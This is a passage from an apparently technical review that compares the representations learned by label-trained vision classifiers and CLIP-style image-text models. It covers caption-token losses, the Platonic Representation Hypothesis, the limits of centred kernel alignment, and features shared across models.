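When trained on a selected 1.3% of the images, the image-only encoder beat CLIP overall on questions about text and charts. A vision encoder therefore doesn't need captions to learn features that let a language model answer these questions. The gain was largest for charts, as expected from the selection, and CLIP still scored higher on OCRBench, a test of text recognition. No CLIP model was trained on the selected images, so the comparison shows the effect of selecting images but not which loss makes better use of them.

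These results fit with those of Liu and colleagues if captions speed up the learning of features that image-only training also acquires. Lin's parrot captions could help explain why, because training on a caption that repeats a printed word rewards reading directly. But reading in Fan and colleagues' tests also relies on a language model, which learned from questions and answers to interpret the image vectors. An image-only encoder may distinguish "pizza" from "piazza" on a sign without having a multimodal unit for either, and the tests don't check for such units.

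### Caption words as class labels

Researchers can also use text without CLIP's loss, by treating the words in each caption as class labels. Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues trained AlexNet this way in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015), using 99.2 million Flickr photographs with titles, captions and hashtags. They removed the 500 most common words, such as "the" and "of", and trained the network to predict which of the next 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 most common words accompanied each photograph.

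To keep a few words from dominating the training, the researchers picked a word at random, each with the same chance, and then a random photograph whose caption contained it. For that update, only the chosen word counted as correct, and even other words from the same caption counted as wrong.

Joulin and colleagues compared this AlexNet with one trained on ImageNet's labels, using linear classifiers on the layer before the output. The word-trained network did slightly better on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC (62.4% vs. 59.8%) and about equally well on indoor scenes and human actions. It did worse on flowers (69.7% vs. 80.3%) and on ImageNet's own classes (34.9% vs. 53.6%). ImageNet's many fine-grained categories probably help with flowers. When the team used GoogLeNet instead of AlexNet, ImageNet's labels gave better features on all of these tests.

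The word-trained AlexNet may also organise its features differently. On a map of its vectors, baseball, field hockey, ice hockey and roller skating formed one large group, although they look quite different, and each sport remained separate within it. The team attributes this to captions that sometimes contain "sports" and sometimes the name of the sport. ImageNet's labels never add the general word. The grouping resembles the themes of CLIP's units, though this AlexNet was trained with a softmax loss and had no text encoder. But this is one example from one map, and the two AlexNets learned from different photographs, which may explain some of the grouping.

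Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, revived the idea under the name SuperClass. It uses the tokens of the raw caption (words or parts of words) as labels, has no text encoder and needs no large batches. Huang and colleagues report that it outperforms CLIP on a range of image tasks and on tasks that combine images with language. If these results hold, a network can learn good features from captions without matching them to images, and the text may matter more than the contrastive loss.

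Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCLIP*, combined both losses. Their method adds one linear layer to CLIP's image encoder, which predicts the caption's tokens. Common tokens say little about an image, so each token c gets a weight

w_c = ln( D / (1 + n_c) )

where D is the number of captions and n_c is the number that contain the token. A token found in 10% of captions has a weight of about 2.3, and one found in 0.01% has a weight of about 9.2. If a caption contained only these two, their target shares would be 20% and 80%. The extra loss is softmax cross-entropy, as for class labels, but averaged over the caption's tokens according to these shares.

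This loss can reward details that caption matching rarely requires. In a sample of 10 million web captions, Zhao and colleagues found 219 that mention both a bear and a river, only two of which also specify whether something is inside or outside. A batch of about 16,000 pairs would contain such a caption roughly once in 300 updates, and CLIP would then need a similar caption in the same batch to make the word useful for matching. Even without such a pair, the token loss rewards the encoder for predicting "inside" whenever the word appears.

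With the same images and captions, the addition raised a smaller model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 60.5% to 63.5%, and its linear-probe accuracy from 75.6% to 77.1%. It also helped the encoder separate the objects in an image, raising its score on Pascal VOC from 57.8 to 65.5. In a larger model trained on 25 times as many examples, the zero-shot gain was only one point, from 79.0% to 80.0%, so some of the benefit may be faster learning.

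The token loss also changed which words the model associated most strongly with images. In CLIP, nouns such as "zebras", "giraffes" and "kites" ranked highest. With the token loss, "sleeping", "laying" and "inside" moved into the top 20. This suggests the encoder captured more about actions and positions. The evidence is indirect, because the ranking also depends on the text vectors, and a high average similarity doesn't mean the model applies a word to the right images.

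Zhao and colleagues also found that training CLIP only on long machine-written captions lowered its average zero-shot accuracy on 38 datasets from 43.4% to 27.8%. Adding the token loss raised accuracy only to 31.4%. Their best results came from using short captions for matching and long ones for the token loss. Santurkar and colleagues found that more descriptive text improved CLIP, but they tested it with a linear probe, which needs only the image vectors. Zero-shot classification also needs good text vectors for short phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and training only on long descriptions gives the text encoder few examples of these.

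### Which factor explains which property

The controlled experiments assign different properties to different causes.

| Property | Best-supported cause | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness to new kinds of test image | The training images | Fang and colleagues |
| Tolerance of unbalanced data | Options that change with each batch, helped by descriptive text | Wen and colleagues |
| Better features for new classes than labels give | The loss, then varied and descriptive captions | Santurkar and colleagues |
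| Telling car models apart | Captions, at 10 million images | Liu and colleagues |
| Reading printed words | Captions or a large supply of images with text | Liu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues |
| Less saliency on the background | Possibly captions | Kibria and Lafond |
| Recording actions and positions | Possibly a loss on each caption word | Zhao and colleagues |

None of these experiments examined single units, so the cause of CLIP's multimodal units remains open. ImageNet-Captions is poorly suited to studying them because ImageNet has few drawings and little lettering. A better test would be to train two networks on the same web images, including drawings and lettering, using full captions for one and only the class names found in those captions for the other, and then count the multimodal units in each. Shape bias needs to be tested the same way, with identical cropping for both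 networks.

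## How far the two kinds of network agree

ImageNet classifiers and CLIP agree a good deal, especially in their early layers and on broad categories. How much they agree beyond that depends on the measure and the test images. If good vision networks end up with much the same representation whatever their training objective, the differences between the two kinds should shrink as networks improve.

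### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and networks are supposed to recover the same world from either.

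To measure agreement between networks A and B, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k images closest to image i in network A, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for network B. If four of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that image contributes 0.4.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the features of 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on more tasks in a varied benchmark agreed more with each other, while weak models differed from each other in many ways. Strong models may also share more training images, which could explain part of the trend.

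Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models. CLIP agreed with the language models more than other vision models did, but its agreement fell after further training on ImageNet labels, so the objective still made a difference. Agreement reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

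They expect convergence partly because fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one. By this argument, AlexNet and VGG, which learned a single task, are under less pressure to converge than networks trained on more varied tasks.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. The dot product of its vectors for observations a and b approaches

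log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. This depends only on how often things coincide in the world, so learners trained on images and on text should arrive at the same similarities. The proof requires every event to correspond to exactly one image and one text, with no information lost. A caption such as "my dog" breaks that condition, because it fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and they found more agreement when captions were more detailed. The argument also doesn't cover classifiers trained on labels.

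### Centred kernel alignment

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per coordinate of network A's vectors, with each column's average subtracted, and let Y be the same for network B. The linear version is

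CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number results from computing the dot product of every pair of images in each network and taking the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose three made-up networks represent four photographs as follows. The first number stands for the object and the second for the scene.

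| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog in snow | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Dog on beach | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (3, 0) |
| Car in snow | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 0) |
| Car on beach | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 0) |

A linear probe can read both the object and the scene perfectly from networks A and B, while C retains no information about the scene. Yet the CKA is 18/82, or 0.22, between A and B, and 0.99 between A and C. CKA compares what is salient in two networks, so it can almost entirely miss a difference in what can be decoded from them.

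CKA has the same blind spot on real networks. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite evidence that removing low-variance directions barely changes CKA, even when it substantially lowers a probe's accuracy. They also prove that CKA can be too sensitive. If two sets of vectors are identical, moving one image's vector far enough away in one set drastically lowers the CKA between them. So does moving a whole class further from the others, even if the same linear classifier still separates them equally well.

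CKA also does not depend on which units carry a feature. In Bau's test, rotating the vectors of AlexNet's fifth layer removed most of the layer's detectors, yet such a rotation leaves the CKA with the original layer at exactly 1. A high CKA is therefore no evidence that two networks have the same units.

Other measures have other blind spots, and their results often conflict. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, reports that the measures disagree even on whether deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

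### Replies to the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can appear to agree more for purely statistical reasons. Even for unrelated random vectors, CKA rises with the ratio of the vectors' number of dimensions to the number of images. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers from two networks and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

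Their correction shuffles the pairing of images and captions many times and recomputes the score each time, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

max( 0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ) )

The correction turns a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17, for example. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with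 CKA.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also object to the evidence from shared neighbours, because it came from only 1,024 image-caption pairs. Suppose 11 photographs in a collection of 1,000 show dogs. Any two networks that recognise dogs will give each dog the other ten as its nearest neighbours, so they will score perfectly on the dogs. In a collection of a million photographs with 11,000 dogs, one network might choose ten dogs of the same breed, while the other chooses ten in similar scenes. The score would then be close to zero, although neither network has changed.

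Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement score between DINOv2 and a language model, measured with ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. When they instead let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of its size, the score stayed about the same. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words.

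Agreement fell much less between networks that take the same kind of input. In the large collections, scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 both for DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder and for two language models. DINOv2 and CLIP share many neighbours even when the comparison requires fine distinctions, so the sharp drop in agreement between images and text doesn't mean that vision networks trained with and without captions disagree as much. However, neither DINOv2 nor CLIP learned from class labels.

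Later replies question what shared neighbours can show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour scores and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a difference between their results is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks measures from strict to lenient and places shared neighbours near the lenient end.

### Grouping by training objective

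Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether vision models that are similar on one image dataset are also similar on another. They computed the linear CKA between every two of 64 models, separately on each of 23 datasets. This gave 2,016 similarities per dataset, and the correlation between the similarities from two datasets averaged 0.76.

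When Ciernik and colleagues mapped the models by similarity, the image-text models formed one group and most of the image-only self-supervised models formed another. The models did not group obviously by architecture or size. The image-text models were the most similar to one another. The self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarities changed least across datasets, while those among label-trained models changed most.

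The comparison between image-text models and label-trained models was the least stable. A measured similarity between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier may therefore hold for one set of photographs but not another. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that both kinds of network specialise in the categories they were trained on and behave less predictably on images outside those categories, but they did not test this explanation.

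Their results also suggest that better models do not necessarily have more similar representations. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. There may be several good ways to classify photographs of varied objects in their usual surroundings, but fewer good ways to tell flowers apart.

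The grouping doesn't prove that the loss causes the similarity. No image-text model was trained on ImageNet, only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21K was trained with labels. The groups could therefore reflect the training images, which Fang and colleagues found to matter more than captions for robustness.

### Object dimensions shared by 162 models

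A similarity score doesn't reveal which properties two networks have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for them in 162 models, including ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised models and CLIP-type models:

1. They ran 22,248 photographs through each model, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the vectors just before the output.
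2. For each model, they made a table S of the similarity between every two photographs.
3. They approximated the table as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each photograph.
4. They matched each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model, and averaged the squared cosine similarity of the matches.

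A dimension's universality is this average, corrected for chance. A dimension that every model shared exactly would score 1. The highest score among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54. Two runs of the procedure on the same model typically score only 0.84 for agreement, so the best-shared dimensions reached about 64% of what the method could have detected.

Crowd workers looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension and judged what those photographs had in common. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% had a theme based on meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes combined with a similar appearance. The most shared dimensions mainly separated kinds of object, while the least shared mainly separated photographs of the same kind of object. Dimensions particular to one model contributed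 about as much to that model's similarities as shared ones did.

Mahner and colleagues then tested whether a model's average universality depends on its training:

- **Architecture.** Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, convolutional networks, transformers and other designs did not differ significantly.
- **Task.** ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks did differ. Classifying objects or scenes gave more shared dimensions than tasks such as removing noise, though all of these networks scored low.
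- **Captions.** Vision transformers trained on the same 15 million Flickr images scored somewhat lower with CLIP's loss than with SimCLR's, or with both together, but the difference was not significant.
- **Images.** ImageNet and ImageNet-21K gave similar results, and seven CLIP-type models trained on different web collections varied little.

The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The result for captions supports this only weakly, because it rests on nine networks and the estimated effect was large, at 38% of the variance between them. An average can also hide differences in content, since a CLIP-type model and a classifier could have equally many widely shared dimensions but lack different ones.

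### Agreement with human similarity judgements

To compare these shared dimensions with how people judge similarity, Mahner and colleagues used the same kind of odd-one-out judgements as Mehta and Bonner. For each set of three photographs, they paired the two with the most similar values in a model and took the third as the model's choice. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it matched people's choices (a correlation of 0.76) and the better it predicted activity in a high-level visual area of macaque brains (0.74).

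The researchers also split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half matched human choices in 42% of cases and the less shared half in 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is consistent but small, and neither half predicts people's choices well alone. In a further test, universality rose in eight of nine models trained to imitate human similarity judgements. This suggests that shared dimensions and human-like similarities are connected, but not that one produces the other in ordinary training.

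Mahner and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons with brains and behaviour, including work by Muttenthaler and colleagues in 2023. In those studies, training data and objective often mattered more than architecture or scale once researchers controlled for other factors. Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks fit this pattern, since changing only the labels brought them closer to human judgements. Convergence among models and closeness to people may therefore respond differently to the objective, because universality describes a model relative to 161 others and can stay the same while the model moves towards or away from human judgements.

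### Edges, curves and Rosetta Neurons

Single features agree most clearly in the first layers, where many networks learn edge filters like AlexNet's. Huh and colleagues note that similar filters are common in biological vision.

Some units in later layers also have counterparts in other networks. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched different vision models for units that respond to the same parts of the same images, and called the matches Rosetta Neurons. Huh and colleagues describe them as a common dictionary that the models learned independently. These matches are better evidence of shared units than a high CKA, because rotating a network's features changes its units but not its CKA. But the search was designed to find what networks have in common, so it doesn't establish how much of each network has no match.

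### Universal Sparse Autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on three networks at once: a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, the image-text model SigLIP and the image-only model DINOv2. They were looking for both features the networks share and features specific to individual networks. At each training step, the autoencoder encodes the vectors of one randomly chosen network as a few active features out of 6,144, and is trained to reconstruct the vectors of all three networks from those features. This favours features that mean the same thing in every network.

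The shared features ranged from simple to complex and included yellow, blue, curves, thin wiry objects, dog faces, bolts and the faces of animals in a group. When Thasarathan and colleagues generated images to activate the curve feature in each network, DINOv2 responded more strongly than the others, particularly to large curves. A feature that all three networks share can therefore differ in scale between them.

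To measure how evenly a feature is spread over the networks, they counted how often it was active in each and computed

evenness = −(1/ln 3) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is network i's share of the activations. A feature used equally by all three scores 1, one used equally by two scores ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63, and one used by a single network scores 0. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second cluster lay around 0.6. Few belonged to only one network.

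Features can be equally common in all three networks without being active in the same places. A stricter test measures the share of a feature's activations in one network that coincide with activations in both of the others. This share was 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the label-trained transformer. For roughly the 100 most important features, it was between 50% and 80%. Features that the networks often shared also tended to matter more for reconstructing the vectors.

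The features found only in DINOv2 were mostly spatial. Some responded to lines running towards a vanishing point, some to tilted views, and others to the top face of a box or objects at different depths. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which matches different crops of an image and predicts hidden patches. SigLIP had features that responded both to a thing and to text related to it, much like CLIP's multimodal units. This comparison is more direct than Goh's with a single Inception unit, because the same dictionary also described a network trained on labels. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, since SigLIP also learned from different images.

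The proportion of shared features depends heavily on the method. Only 23% of the joint features closely matched a feature from an autoencoder trained on SigLIP alone, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the label-trained transformer. Joint training may uncover shared features that separate training misses, or it may merge distinct features.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, make the opposite criticism, that the method aligns the networks too loosely. In their test with DINO and CLIP's two encoders, it scored 0.22 for concept alignment and their own method scored 0.80. The higher score makes SPARC's dictionary easier to use for comparisons, but it doesn't show that the networks agree, because SPARC forces every network to use the same active features for each input.

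### Why early features and broad categories agree

Researchers can use model stitching to test whether two networks are compatible. The first layers of one network feed the later layers of the other through a small trained layer. If the combined network still works, the second network can use what the first one computed. Huh and colleagues report that in 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together networks trained on ImageNet and on Places with good results, and that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Using CKA, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues also found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar late ones.

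A likely reason is that edges, colours and simple textures are useful for almost any visual task, so networks learn them from either labels or captions. The loss also acts most directly on the last layers. In the earlier comparison of nine classification losses, the choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network. Some early agreement may not depend on training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet.

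Both kinds of network still represent broad categories in their late layers because a classifier and CLIP both have to separate dogs from cars. But the classifier is trained to distinguish photographs of dogs only by breed, while CLIP is trained to distinguish them by whatever people mention in the captions.

A similarity score gives little weight to these finer differences if they account for little of the variance across the test images. For example, Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP represents the spelling of printed words largely in separate directions of its output. On photographs without lettering, CLIP's output should vary little along those directions, so CLIP could score as very similar to a network that does not recognize written words. Adding pictures of signs and book covers to the test set would lower the score without any change to either network.
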